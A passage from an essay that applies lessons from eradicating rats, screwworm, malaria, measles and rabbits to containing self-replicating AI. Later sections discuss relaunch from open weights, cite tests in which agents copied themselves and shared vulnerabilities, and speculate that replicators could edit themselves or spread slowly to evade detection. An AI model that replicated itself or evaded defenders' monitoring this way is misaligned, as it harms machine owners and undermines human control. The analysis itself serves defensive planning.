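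*Review of rat invasion biology* (Russell, Towns and Clout, 2008) collects records of rats reaching islands in New Zealand. Wardens find new rats every year on Ulva Island, which is 800 m from the much larger Stewart Island. Across the country, 85% of responses with traps or poison stopped the arriving rats from establishing. If one rat a year reached an island and 15% of arrivals established, the mean time until rats established would be 6.7 years, and the island would have a 22% chance of going ten years without an established population. If killing rats on the opposite shore halved the number of arrivals, the mean time would double to about 13 years and the ten-year chance would rise to 47%. Halving the share of failed responses would have the same effect.

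In the New Zealand records, Norway rats took 4.5 years on average to reinvade an island, and ship rats took about seven. Those averages include only reinvaded islands, so the mean for all cleared islands must be longer. The 85% is probably a little too high, because it counts ten responses as successes on the grounds that nobody saw further signs of rats, although nobody found a body. Rats had reinvaded two of those islands within three years.

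The arrival rate is hard to measure. *Targeted Mop up and Robust Response Tools* reports that eight possums entered a cleared New Zealand valley in two years, which is consistent with a true rate of 1.9 to 7.6 a year. The range would be wider if possums tend to arrive together. Arriving together also makes them more likely to establish a population, because two possums that arrive in the same month can breed, unlike two that arrive years apart.

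### The rat that swam to Otata

In November 2004 James Russell, then a doctoral student at the University of Auckland, and New Zealand's Department of Conservation tested how hard it is to catch a single invading rat. They put a radio collar on an adult male Norway rat and released it on Motuhoropapa, a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares.

According to the experiment's *Supplementary Methods*, the researchers gave the rat 26 days to settle and then placed 15 stations across its home range. Each station had a baited snap trap, a wax block to show tooth marks and a tunnel with an ink card to record footprints. Radio tracking showed that the rat was close to the stations every night, so it probably found them and left them alone. The researchers then ringed its den with more traps, baited with salmon and salami, and later brought in trained dogs.

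None of this worked, and after ten weeks the radio signal disappeared. Droppings with matching DNA turned up on the island of Otata, 400 m away across open sea. A trap baited with penguin meat caught the rat there 18 weeks after its release, according to Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* (2005).

A single rat may have been unusually wary, but there is a general reason to expect newcomers to be hard to catch. Russell, Towns and Clout point out that traps and bait work on crowded rats because those rats are short of food, whereas a rat alone on an island has plenty. If managers estimated the probability of detection while rats were common, their estimate would therefore be too high for a new arrival.

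The swim also cast doubt on the earlier explanation for some early reappearances of rats on the Noises, the island group that includes Motuhoropapa and Otata. Norway rats reinvaded the group six times between 1981 and 2002. Experts had attributed the early reappearances to failed eradications because they thought these rats could swim only about 300 m, or 600 m in warm water. Russell and colleagues now think swimming was the more likely cause.

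### Telling survivors from newcomers

DNA can settle such questions if someone sampled the island's animals before the removal, as well as animals from the places newcomers might come from. Geneticists measure how common each variant of a marker is in each population, then calculate how likely the new animal's combination of variants would be in each.

Suppose one variant of a genetic marker accounts for 60% of the copies on the island and 10% on the mainland. Then 36% of island rats (0.6²) would inherit it from both parents, compared with 1% of mainland rats (0.1²), so this combination would be 36 times as common on the island. If a rat had two copies of such a variant at each of three independent markers, the ratio would rise to about 47,000 (36³).

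On Pearl Island, 225 m from Stewart Island, a rat appeared nine months after helicopters dropped poison bait in 2005. Geneticists tested eleven rats caught after that and found that none matched the old population. The baiting had apparently worked, and rats had swum across sooner than expected. On Henderson, the same kind of evidence suggested that some rats had survived the baiting. Eradicating rats from Henderson therefore requires a bait that every rat will eat, while keeping them off Pearl Island requires traps along its shore and perhaps fewer rats on the other side of the channel.

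Genetic tests have also shown how many animals arrived. *Tracking re-invasion of mice on offshore havens* reports that the new populations on Te Pākeka/Maud Island and Tonga Island may each have started from a single pregnant female, whereas many mice reached a third island within a short time. The Department of Conservation changed its precautions as a result.

The method can mislead if the newcomers came from a place nobody sampled, because the test may then return the closer of two poor matches. The original population also can't be sampled once it is dead.

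### The screwworm's return

Sterile flies released in Panama kept the New World screwworm from spreading north for years, but cases surged there in 2023. The screwworm then spread through Central America, reaching Mexico in late 2024 and Texas in June 2026.

KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) lists the causes FAO has identified, including more movement of animals, illegal livestock trade, and gaps in surveillance and response. In the formula, moving infested cattle raises the number of arrivals, and poor surveillance raises the chance that each one establishes. FAO's list does not show how much each cause contributed.

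The first American case was in a three-week-old calf in South Texas. Officials set up a 20-kilometre zone around it, restricted animal movement and sped up releases of sterile flies. Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, said there was "no reason to believe" the screwworm fly would establish itself if everyone followed the rules, according to CNN's *Flesh-eating New World screwworm detected in Texas calf*. Within days, inspectors had confirmed cases in a calf and a dog hundreds of miles apart.

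Detections fell sharply in August and September, according to KEDT's *New World screwworm cases surge to 79* (2026), but officials then confirmed 36 infestations in October and 104 in November. By 29 November there had been 191 in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, and 97 were still active. Two of the infested animals were wild elk, which nobody can inspect and treat as ranchers do cattle. Rollins's confidence now looks premature, although a cold winter could still help, as it did in the 1950s.

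The programme had too few sterile flies for an outbreak on this scale. In 2012 the barrier in Panama needed at most 50 million a week, whereas the factory built for the campaign in Mexico could produce 500 million. Under Knipling's model, a release that is too small relative to the wild population fails altogether, so spreading the barrier's flies over a far larger area was unlikely to work. KERA News' *Two more Texas screwworm infections found in animals far apart, USDA says* (2026) reports that the US Department of Agriculture planned to raise production at plants abroad while it built a new one in Texas.

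Rebuilding that capacity is expensive. At the older price of $1.40 per thousand flies, releasing 500 million a week would cost about $36 million a year, not including the new factory, compared with roughly $5.5 million for the barrier.

### Malaria after the eradication programme

Malaria can return when control stops before the disease is gone. Between 1955 and 1969, WHO led a worldwide eradication programme that relied mainly on spraying the inside walls of houses with DDT to kill mosquitoes. Where transmission seemed to have ended, countries stopped spraying and depended on surveillance to catch any remaining cases.

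Sri Lanka had 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946 and only 17 in 1963, 11 of them from abroad. It stopped spraying in 1964, when there were 150 cases. Surveillance also weakened, and people were moving around the country for mining and farming. In 1969 there were 538,000 cases, an average increase of more than fivefold a year.

Spraying had lowered R without changing R0. The mosquitoes and the climate were still there, so R rose above 1 again as the effect of the spraying wore off.

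*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reports 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. The table lists five of them.

| Place | Low point | What changed | Later level |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 100,000 cases in 1965 | American supplies of DDT ended | 6 million cases in 1976 |
| Indonesia | Under 6,000 cases in 1963 | American aid ended | 346,000 cases in 1973 |
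| Sri Lanka | 17 cases in 1963 | The government stopped spraying | 538,000 cases in 1969 |
| Thailand | 1.7% of blood slides positive in 1969 | Foreign aid wound down | 8.0% within six years |
| Zanzibar | Under 5% of people infected in 1967 | The country's leader suspended spraying | 54% on the main island in 1973 |

Published accounts attributed 68 of the 75 resurgences (91%) at least partly to a weakened control programme, and the most common reason for the weakening was a shortage of money. They attributed 59% to conditions that favoured transmission, such as migration, and 32% to resistance to drugs or insecticides. Most resurgences had more than one suggested cause.

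These percentages count opinions, and only 16% of the suggested causes came with a detailed analysis. Weakened programmes still made up 60% of the causes that were analysed in detail. The review did not count programmes that weakened without a resurgence, so the 91% does not measure how likely malaria is to return when a programme weakens. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* argues that resurgence is avoidable where people keep better access to treatment or lasting control of mosquitoes.

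Eliminating malaria completely seems to make resurgence much less likely. Of 50 programmes that did so, only four appear among the resurgences. Some of the 50 probably had an easier task, but Cohen and colleagues note that Taiwan and others stayed free of malaria despite conditions that suited it. They also found that the countries now attempting elimination are about as rich as the successful ones were in the 1960s.

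### Why success weakens a programme

Cohen and colleagues trace most of the financial and operational failures to an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox. As a programme succeeds, fewer people see the disease, and it becomes harder to justify paying to prevent it. In Swaziland, malaria stopped looking like a public health problem in the 1950s, and by the end of the 1960s the control programme had cut its staff from 36 to seven. Epidemics with thousands of cases followed. Mauritius had eliminated malaria and been certified malaria-free when officials scaled back mosquito control and stopped regular testing.

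A budget tied to the number of cases will tend to fail just before eradication, because funding shrinks while each remaining case becomes more expensive to find. At some point R, the average number of new infections each case causes, rises back above 1. Donors may be especially prone to cutting funding this way, since they do not suffer the epidemic and can move their money to a more visible problem elsewhere.

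*Resurgence of malaria in the Amhara Region, Ethiopia (2014–2024)* reports that malaria transmission has risen since 2018, though it had declined for years before the region began an elimination strategy in 2017. The paper suggests that earlier success may have made health workers less vigilant.

### Measles

Measles has recently returned to several rich countries that had eliminated it. Canada lost its elimination status in November 2025 after an outbreak that lasted more than a year and caused over 5,000 cases (Ljunggren and Steenhuysen, *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades*). Spain and the United Kingdom have also lost theirs (The Korea Times, *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports*, 2026). On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization withdrew elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia.

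The United States had fewer than 4,500 confirmed measles cases in its 25 years of elimination, then more than 2,200 in 2025 and 5,400 so far in 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *U.S. loses measles elimination status after first eradicating the disease* (2026). Travellers brought the disease in throughout, but it became more likely to spread once it arrived because fewer parents were vaccinating their children.

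A small fall in vaccination can let measles spread again. Experts usually say that 95% of people need the vaccine, and two doses protect 97% of those who receive them. If 95% coverage is just enough to prevent sustained spread, about 92% of people are immune at that level, which implies an R0 (the average number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune) of roughly 13. At 90% coverage, each case would infect about 1.6 others even if the unvaccinated people were spread evenly. They usually live near one another, which makes outbreaks worse.

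Losing measles elimination status has few practical consequences, but it is a reminder that measures against the disease must continue after elimination. Gulf News' *Measles resurgence ends elimination status in the US and Mexico* quotes Jarbas Barbosa, director of the Pan American Health Organization, as saying that elimination is "not a trophy that is won once".

### Published weights as a lasting source

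If a self-replicating AI used an open-weight model, anyone who had downloaded the weights could start it again after defenders had shut down every active copy. The downloaded weights would be a source of reinvasion that is harder to find and remove than the rats on Stewart Island or the screwworms in South America.

In the formula for re-establishment, an arrival would be someone launching a new replicator from stored weights. The replicator's chance of establishing depends on R and on the number of copies, *n*, that the person starts. Under the simple model used earlier for extinction by chance, this probability is 1 − (1/R)^*n* if R is above 1. The table assumes ten launches a year, which is purely hypothetical.

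| R for a new copy | Copies per launch | Chance that a launch establishes | Mean time to re-establishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 9% | 13 months |
| 1.1 | 50 | 99% | 5 weeks |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 weeks |
| Below 1 | Any number | 0% | Never |

Deterring nine in ten launches would multiply each of the first three times by ten. Keeping R below 1 would do much more, since every launch would then die out, however many copies it began with. That resembles vaccinating against measles in a country where travellers keep bringing it in. Owners would have to keep repairing their machines and removing copies quickly for as long as the weights existed, so in disease-control terms the result would be elimination rather than eradication.

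A particular set of weights might become less dangerous over time. The weights stay the same while security improves, so a model that could break into many servers in 2026 might be able to break into few of them ten years later. But people can also build better software around old weights, and new security weaknesses keep appearing, so it would be unwise to count on either trend.

Defenders would also have trouble telling survivors from newcomers. Two rat populations differ in their DNA, but a copy that escaped the clean-up and one that someone downloaded yesterday could have identical weights. Investigators would have to look at other evidence, such as the agent's instructions, its passwords and records of which machine it came from. As with rats, they would need to save samples before destroying the population. If the new copies were survivors, defenders would need to search for machines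 they had missed; otherwise, they would need to find whoever launched them.

### What standing surveillance would have to watch

Most downloads of open-weight models are legitimate, so surveillance would have to look for copies that had started running and spreading. Network operators could watch for unusually large transfers, and cloud companies could look for customers whose computers had begun setting up copies elsewhere. Defenders could also leave vulnerable decoy machines online permanently, much as wardens on Ulva Island keep traps set even when they know of no rats there.

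The checks would have to be frequent. Rats take about two years to fill an island, so Russell and colleagues recommend checking every six months, which allows for a missed detection or two. Fitting the same four checks into an AI's growth from one active copy to a thousand would require one every three days if the population doubled every 28 hours, the figure used earlier for household devices. If it doubled every 54 minutes, as in Palisade's chain of servers, a check would be needed roughly every two hours. People could not keep that up by hand for years, so most of the work would have to be automated.

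Somebody would also have to keep paying for surveillance through years without incidents. Cohen and colleagues recommend that malaria programmes become more like routine immunisation, with long-term budgets that do not depend on current case numbers. Companies already pay for protection against ordinary malicious software, which never goes away. Surveillance for AI replicators would probably last longer as part of that work than as a separate programme, because its funding would not depend on recent sightings.

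## Control agents and targets that evolve: myxomatosis in Australian rabbits

A rat that swims to a cleared island is much like the rats that lived there before, so the same traps and poison should still work. Australia's wild rabbits, however, changed during the campaign against them. In 1950 scientists released a virus that killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but within a decade the virus circulating in the wild was usually milder and the rabbits were harder to kill.

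### The release of 1950

Australia's rabbits descend mainly from a small group of wild rabbits brought from Britain in 1859. By 1950 there were probably hundreds of millions, and they ruined crops, caused soil erosion and competed with livestock for pasture.

Myxoma virus comes from South America, where it causes a harmless skin growth in the tapeti, a forest rabbit. In European rabbits, the species in Australia, it causes myxomatosis, a disease that makes the head and eyelids swell and is usually fatal. Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus on their mouthparts from one rabbit's skin to another's.

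Trials of myxoma virus in the 1930s had failed in dry country without mosquitoes. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) recounts that scientists tried again at five sites in the Murray Valley between March and November 1950, and the virus seemed to die out there too. In December it reappeared, and over the summer it spread across much of south-eastern Australia. Floods had allowed mosquitoes to breed in normally dry country, and landholders probably helped spread the virus by moving infected rabbits.

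The original strain killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, and some local populations fell by 99% or more. Nobody could measure the total number of deaths, but researchers who drove for days through formerly infested country saw only occasional survivors and guessed that tens of millions had died. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023) estimate in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* that rabbit numbers fell by over 90%. Much of the reduction lasted. By one estimate, rabbits in the early 1990s were at about 5% of their earlier level in farming areas and 25% in the drier rangelands.

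### How milder strains took over

The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected virus from the field and tested each sample on usually five or six laboratory rabbits. These rabbits were the same species as the wild ones, but their stock had never been exposed to the disease, so they provided a fixed standard. Fenner's group sorted the samples into five grades of virulence.

| Grade | Share of infected rabbits killed | Average survival time |
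|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 99.5% | Up to 13 days |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3 | 70–95% | 17–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | Under 50% | Not determined |

Survival time mattered because a test on six rabbits can show a difference between 11 and 15 days, but it is too small to distinguish a strain that kills 99% from one that kills 99.8%.

Within two years, strains that killed 90% to 99% of infected rabbits dominated in the wild, even though people kept releasing the original virus, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Grade 3 strains were then the most common for about 30 years.

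The original strain killed a rabbit in 10 to 12 days, which left mosquitoes little time to pick up the virus. Rabbits with a milder strain lived longer with large amounts of virus in their skin, so they infected more mosquitoes. But the mildest strains also spread poorly, because the rabbit's immune system soon controlled them.

A simple formula describes this trade-off. Let *b* be the number of rabbits that one infected rabbit infects per day, α the daily rate at which infected rabbits die of the disease, and γ the daily rate at which they recover. The average infectious period *T* is then 1/(α + γ), so

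R = b/(α + γ)

If *b* and γ did not depend on virulence, the strain with the lowest α would always spread best, and the virus would evolve towards harmlessness. But myxoma virus must infect the skin heavily to reach mosquitoes, and a heavy infection tends to kill the rabbit. The next table uses invented numbers to show how a strain of medium virulence can have the highest R.

| Strain | *b* | α | γ | Infected rabbits that die | R | Population killed in one outbreak |
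|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 100% | 2.5 | 89% |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 83% | 6.7 | 83% |
| Mild | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 2.0 | 8% |

The last column uses a standard result for an outbreak in a well-mixed population with no immunity. The share that eventually becomes infected, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−R*z*). The medium strain kills a smaller share of the rabbits it infects than the severe strain does, but it infects almost the whole population, so it kills nearly as many rabbits overall. This may partly explain why rabbit numbers stayed low after the virus became milder.

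Experiments with fleas support the trade-off. Kerr and colleagues report that rabbits were most likely to infect fleas if they lived for several weeks with active disease and then died. Rabbits that recovered were poor sources of virus, whichever strain they had.

### Resistance at Lake Urana

The rabbits were changing as well. Marshall and Fenner, in *Studies in the Epidemiology of Infectious Myxomatosis of Rabbits*, measured this at Lake Urana in New South Wales, where the disease returned every summer. They caught young rabbits that had not yet had it, raised them to four months old, and infected them with a preserved grade 3 strain called KM13. Because the strain was always the same, any fall in deaths had to come from the rabbits. Marshall and Douglas (1961), in *Studies in the epidemiology of infectious myxomatosis of rabbits*, added a later group.

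| Year of capture | Earlier outbreaks at the lake | Rabbits tested | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 2 | 41 | 88% |
| 1954 | 3 | 116 | 80% |
| 1955 | 4 | 31 | 45% |
| 1956 | 5 | 35 | 54% |
| 1958 | 7 | 142 | 26% |

The strain had not weakened, since it still killed 88% of laboratory rabbits at the end. The apparent rise between 1955 and 1956 may be due to chance because both groups were small, but the overall fall is too large to explain that way.

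Resistance also helped rabbits survive the original virus. At two sites in Victoria, the virus killed 86% and 90% of wild rabbits instead of 99.8%. At a death rate of 86%, about 70 times as many infected rabbits survive as at 99.8%. Hot weather may have saved some of the survivors, although Marshall and Douglas cite evidence that moderate heat does not help ordinary rabbits against this strain.

The milder virus probably made resistance evolve faster. After the first outbreak at Lake Urana, only 22% of the surviving rabbits were immune. The others had apparently escaped infection, so their survival was not evidence of genetic resistance. Many males that recovered from the original strain were also sterile. Once milder strains took over, nearly every survivor had caught the disease and recovered, and more of the males could breed. Marshall and Fenner thought resistance would have developed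 very slowly if only the original strain had been present.

Cooke and colleagues combined tests from 1950 to 1995 and found that resistance rose rapidly for the first ten years, then levelled off for 10 to 15 years. They suggest that as rabbits became numerous again, many that survived the disease then starved. In the late 1960s, a fifth of the young rabbits at Lake Urana recovered from myxomatosis but died soon afterwards, apparently from lack of food.

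The second rise in resistance followed the introduction of European rabbit fleas, which spread the virus in winter. The geneticist Rendel had predicted that fleas would slow the evolution of resistance by leaving fewer survivors. Resistance instead rose faster than during the plateau, though more slowly than in the 1950s. Nobody has measured resistance in Australia's wild rabbits for almost 30 years.

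### The genes behind resistance

The virus had also reached France in 1952, when a landowner infected two rabbits on his estate, and Britain the following year. *Parallel adaptation of rabbit populations to myxoma virus* (Alves, Carneiro, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) compared the protein-coding genes of rabbits collected before and after the disease arrived in Australia, France and Britain. The same gene variants had become more common in all three countries, and many were in genes involved in immunity. Resistance came from the combined effect of many genes.

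According to virology.ws, most of the variants were already present in the older museum specimens, so the rabbits did not need new mutations. The virus killed most of the animals without helpful variants, and the survivors' descendants repopulated the land.

### Renewed virulence

In 1965 Fenner and Francis Ratcliffe predicted that resistance in rabbits would favour more virulent strains of the virus. Resistance lowers the death rate from infection (α) and raises the recovery rate (γ), so a medium strain behaves like a mild one and a severe strain like a medium one. Ross and Sanders, in *Changes in the virulence of myxoma virus strains in Britain*, cite early evidence from Victoria, where virus collected between 1970 and 1974 was more virulent in an area with very resistant rabbits than elsewhere in the state. In Britain, 36% of the samples tested in 1981 were of grade 2, and fewer than 2%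 were of the less virulent grade 4.

Later strains could be as deadly as the original. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, tested viruses collected between 2012 and 2015. In their first trial, three of the five strains killed every laboratory rabbit within 9 to 13 days, while another was much milder. The severe strains caused a different illness from the one Fenner had studied. Rabbits often died with few of the usual swellings, after their immune systems failed and bacteria invaded their organs.

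Because the illness had changed, the modern grades are not directly comparable with the old ones. A strain that kills many laboratory rabbits may also kill fewer resistant wild ones. Kerr and colleagues describe the process as an arms race between virus and rabbit. Cooke and colleagues argue that the history does not fit a strict arms race, and the long plateau in resistance supports their view.

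### Rabbit haemorrhagic disease

A second virus began spreading among Australia's rabbits in 1995, when rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (RHDV), which destroys the liver, escaped from trials on an island off South Australia. Cooke and Fenner report in *RHD and the biological control of wild rabbits* that it reduced rabbit numbers mainly in dry regions and had less effect in cooler, wetter areas. Rabbits under five weeks old resist the disease, and antibodies from their mothers can also protect them.

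Another strain, RHDV2, appeared in Europe in 2010. Hall, Mahar and colleagues identified it in an Australian wild rabbit in May 2015 (*Emerging Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Virus 2 (RHDVb), Australia*, 2015). It can partly overcome immunity to the older strains and can kill very young rabbits. *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia* describes these abilities as a likely reason it has displaced the earlier virus around the world. They also make it more useful against rabbits, but RHDV2 infects several species of hares and cottontails too, so it threatens wildlife elsewhere.

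The government released another strain, from Korea, in 2017, according to *Rabbit hemorrhagic disease virus 2, 2010–2023*. Cooke and Fenner credit RHDV with substantial economic and environmental benefits. *Age and Infectious Dose Significantly Affect Disease Progression after RHDV2 Infection* reports that rabbits still cost Australian agriculture more than A$200 million a year and threaten over 300 native species. The viruses have suppressed rabbits for more than 70 years without eradicating them from the mainland.

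### How incomplete removal selects for survivors

When some individuals survive a removal method because of a heritable trait, that trait becomes more common in the next generation. Suppose a method kills 99% of ordinary animals but only half of those with a protective trait, and one animal in 1,000 has the trait at first. In the table, the population regrows fully between rounds and offspring reliably inherit the trait.

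| Round | Animals with protection before the round | Share of the population killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 71% | 64% |
| 4 | 99% | 50% |

The first two rounds look like successes, but by the third the method has largely stopped working. A manager who judged the campaign by its early kill rates would have little warning of the decline.

Survival by luck slows this process. In the example, protected animals are 50 times as likely to survive as ordinary ones, but they would be only about nine times as likely if 5% of all animals never encountered the method. Slowing the process doesn't help an eradication campaign, because the lucky survivors would still restore the population.

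Using several methods at once is more useful than using them one after another. If one animal in 1,000 can survive each of two methods, and the two kinds of protection are unrelated, only one in a million can survive both. The campaign that cleared the possums from Kapiti Island had this advantage because it combined traps, poison and dogs. When methods are used in turn and the population has time to recover in between, the survivors of each can multiply before the next begins.

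### How an AI replicator could change

Exact copies of a weight file cannot evolve resistance, but an AI replicator could change in other ways.

| Type of change | What has happened | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Edited instructions or software | Palisade's agents set up copies in different ways | An agent works out how defenders find copies and changes the next one to avoid it |
| Inherited notes | OpenAI's agents shared vulnerabilities on a message board | Copies pass on a growing record of defences to avoid |
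| A different model | Agents in Palisade's and Anthropic's tests installed models other than their own | A population switches models after defenders learn to detect the first |

None of these experiments followed a population while defenders were removing copies. They show that copies can vary and that agents can share information, but not that such a population would evolve resistance.

If self-replicating AI evolved resistance to a control measure, it could do so much faster than rabbits did. The rabbits at Lake Urana could not change their own genes, and it took seven annual outbreaks for the death rate from the KM13 strain of myxoma virus to fall from nearly 90% to 26%. An AI agent could deliberately edit its instructions, and copies already running could adopt the edit without waiting for a new generation. It could also choose among many published models, much as selection in the rabbits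 drew on genetic variety they already had.

Deliberate changes can still be wrong. An agent that loses contact with a copy may be unable to determine whether defenders found the copy, the owner switched off the machine or the software crashed. A change based on a wrong guess could break the next copy or make it easier to find.

Removal might also favour copies that spread slowly. Suppose one kind makes eight copies a day but is noticed and removed after three hours, while another makes one copy every two days and goes unnoticed for ten days. The fast kind has an R of 1 and the slow kind an R of 5, so defenders who react only to sudden bursts of activity would let the slow kind take over. Nobody has observed this in AI replicators, and a slow copy might be no less harmful, since it could steal passwords or money while spreading very little.

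The same pressure would act on a self-spreading remedy that could alter itself. Versions that spread best would become the most common, whether or not they still removed the replicator. Myxoma virus became milder for this reason, even though the people releasing it wanted it to kill as many rabbits as possible.

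## Choosing containment instead of eradication: spongy moth and emerald ash borer

Rabbits survive in Australia because the viruses never killed them all. In North America, managers deliberately gave up on eradicating two forest insects across most of their range. They now slow the spongy moth's spread at a modest yearly cost. They tried to eradicate the emerald ash borer, then to contain it, and eventually stopped trying to do either.

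### Why the spongy moth can be slowed

The spongy moth has been in the United States for more than 150 years but occupies only about a third of the area with suitable trees (Coleman and Liebhold 2023, *Slow the Spread*). Females cannot fly, and young caterpillars drift only short distances on silk threads. Longer jumps often happen when people move vehicles or household goods that carry egg masses, each of which can hold up to a thousand eggs.

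Massachusetts began the first campaign to eradicate the spongy moth in 1890, about two decades after the moth's release. Crews burned infested trees and poured boiling water on egg masses, but the moth kept spreading. In 1923 the authorities set up a barrier zone from Canada to Long Island. This slowed the moth, but by 1939 it had infested the zone. A second barrier in the 1950s relied on DDT. Rachel Carson criticized the effort in *Silent Spring*, and the moth overran that barrier too.

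Chemists identified the female spongy moth's scent in 1970, which let managers bait traps with an artificial version and find colonies while they were still small. *Model of slowing the spread of gypsy moth* (1998) explains that the moths start isolated colonies ahead of the main population. These colonies grow and merge with the main population, so removing them early slows the whole front.

### How Slow the Spread works

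The national Slow the Spread programme began in 2000. Coleman and Liebhold describe a yearly routine:

1. Trappers set scent-baited traps in a band about 100 km wide along the edge of the infested area. The traps are 2 km apart in the nearer half of the band and 3 km apart in the farther half.
2. A computer program looks for places where traps caught more males than those around them. It has identified about 730 possible colonies a year.
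3. The program recommends doing nothing, setting a denser grid of traps to map the colony, or treating it. It has recommended treatment in only 13% of cases, and state managers can overrule it.
4. If the traps catch fewer than 60 males each, aircraft usually spread artificial scent to disrupt mating. For denser colonies, or where searchers find eggs or pupae, aircraft spray an insecticide, usually the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*.
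5. Trappers return that year or the next to see whether the catch has fallen. By this measure, 91% of the scent treatments and 81% of the insecticide treatments succeeded at least partly.
6. Staff redraw the front where the average catch is ten moths per trap, and move the band with it.

The programme treated only 0.8% of the land in the band in an average year. It can ignore most of the rest because the moth is absent there or any colony is small enough to have a good chance of dying out by itself.

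Before the programme, the moth spread by about 19.6 km a year. From 2000 to 2020 the average was 2.6 km, below the target of 7.8 km, but results varied by year and region. The front retreated almost 10 km in 2004 and advanced 18 km in 2008. It advanced by 9.6 km a year in the northern states, above the target, and retreated in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois.

The 87% reduction may overstate the programme's effect, because it compares recent spread with a historical average from other places. Much of Indiana and Illinois is farmland with scattered trees, where the moth would probably have spread slowly anyway. Changes to the programme itself provide better evidence. When managers narrowed the band to save money, the moth spread faster in the parts they had stopped treating. When they set all the traps 3 km apart in 2012 and 2013, the grid failed to detect new colonies. They then returned to the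 closer spacing in the half of the band nearest the front.

Recent figures from North Carolina also suggest that treatment works. In Haywood County, traps caught 2,656 males in 2024 and 637 after treatment in 2025, according to the state's agriculture department (NCDA&CS, 2026). In Currituck County, where the planned treatment did not happen, the catch rose from 437 to 850. This comparison of two counties was not a controlled experiment, and Haywood's denser population might have declined without treatment.

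### What it costs to hold the line

The programme cost an average of $11.3 million a year between 2000 and 2020, including about $4.6 million for trapping and $5.5 million for treatment. If it slowed a front about 2,500 km long by 17 km a year, it delayed the invasion of roughly 42,000 km² each year, at about $270 per square kilometre.

The benefits are harder to estimate. Coleman and Liebhold cite a 1990s analysis that found benefits of $2.78 per dollar spent if an infestation does damage once, and $21.60 if it does damage every year. A 2008 analysis estimated a ratio of about 3 to 1 and a net benefit of $21 million to $33 million over 20 years. The 2008 ratio and net benefit are hard to reconcile, because 20 years of spending at $11.3 million a year is worth about $154 million at a 4% discount rate, so a net benefit of $33 million would imply a ratio of only about 1.2. That analysis may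 have counted costs differently, but the programme's return is evidently less certain than these ratios suggest.

The benefit-cost ratio of 260 to 1 in the State of Indiana's *Economic Analysis* (2026) is not a plausible return for the whole programme. It divides the benefit of slowing the moth along 135 miles of front by the $14,302 cost of one 650-acre treatment. That cost excludes other traps and treatments, including those in other states, that are partly responsible for holding the front in place.

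Containment also requires money every year. In 2025 Minnesota skipped its spring spraying for the first time in two decades because promised federal funds had not arrived, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota cancels invasive moth treatment after federal funds cut* (2025). The state's agriculture commissioner told CBS News that the moth would probably spread faster and that treating it later would be more complicated and costly. For 2026, the Minnesota Department of Agriculture proposed treating 152,000 acres (*35 Areas in Nine Minnesota Counties Proposed for Spongy Moth Aerial Management*, 2026). That is about half the area the entire programme treated in 2020, though the missed season may not be the only reason the proposed area was so large. The U.S. Forest Service has since reported completing the 2026 treatments with partners in 11 states.

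### Eradicating the same moth elsewhere

Far from the invasion front, managers still eradicate the moth whenever they find it. Federal and state agencies have coordinated such campaigns in 26 states since 1967, with some of the largest treated areas in Oregon and Utah. The Oregon Invasive Species Council's *Investigative Report on Asian Spongy Moth Eradication* (2022) cites an eradication cost of up to $60 million over 40 years, or about $1.5 million a year. That figure excludes traps, annual surveys and seasonal staff.

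Programmes in the west and east use much the same traps and sprays, but new moths arrive less often in the west. A colony in Oregon usually starts when a vehicle or cargo brings moths from far away, so the area may stay clear for years after treatment. Near the eastern front, new colonies soon replace those that are destroyed, because an enormous infested area lies next to them. Slow the Spread treated about 150 colonies a year, and it would have had to continue even if every treatment had succeeded.

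### Emerald ash borer

The emerald ash borer, a green beetle from Asia, was a much harder target. Its larvae tunnel beneath the bark of ash trees and cut off water and nutrients, and most infested North American ash trees die. Officials found it near Detroit in 2002. Siegert and colleagues (2014) used tree rings to date the deaths of ash trees in the area and concluded that the beetle had arrived by the early to mid-1990s.

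A decade's delay makes a large difference because the infested area grows with the square of its radius. An infestation that spreads 3 km a year in every direction covers about 28 km² after one year and about 2,800 km² after ten.

Nobody has found a lure for the borer as powerful as the spongy moth's scent. Traps baited with leaf odours catch some beetles but often miss sparse populations. Infested trees can also look healthy for a year or more, so inspectors can't rely on dying branches to find the edge of an infestation.

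The authorities nevertheless tried to eradicate the borer. In the United States, crews cut down the ash trees within about half a mile of any known to be infested. In Ontario, they cleared a strip of ash about 10 km wide between Lake St Clair and Lake Erie. Beetles were already living beyond the cleared areas, and people were carrying larvae to new places in firewood and nursery trees, so cutting more trees would have helped only if the crews had known where to cut.

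The United States gave up on eradicating the emerald ash borer but kept restrictions on moving ash wood until January 2021, when it ended the federal quarantine and put more effort into biological control. Researchers have released several species of Asian wasps that lay their eggs in the borer's eggs or larvae. Some species have become established and help young ash trees survive, but they have generally not saved mature trees during an outbreak. Owners can protect a valuable tree by paying for insecticide injections every two or three years, but this is practical only for trees in places like city streets, not for whole forests. APHIS, the federal agency responsible for plant pests, still works with partners on the borer but now mainly aims to limit the damage.

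### When to eradicate, slow or leave a moving front

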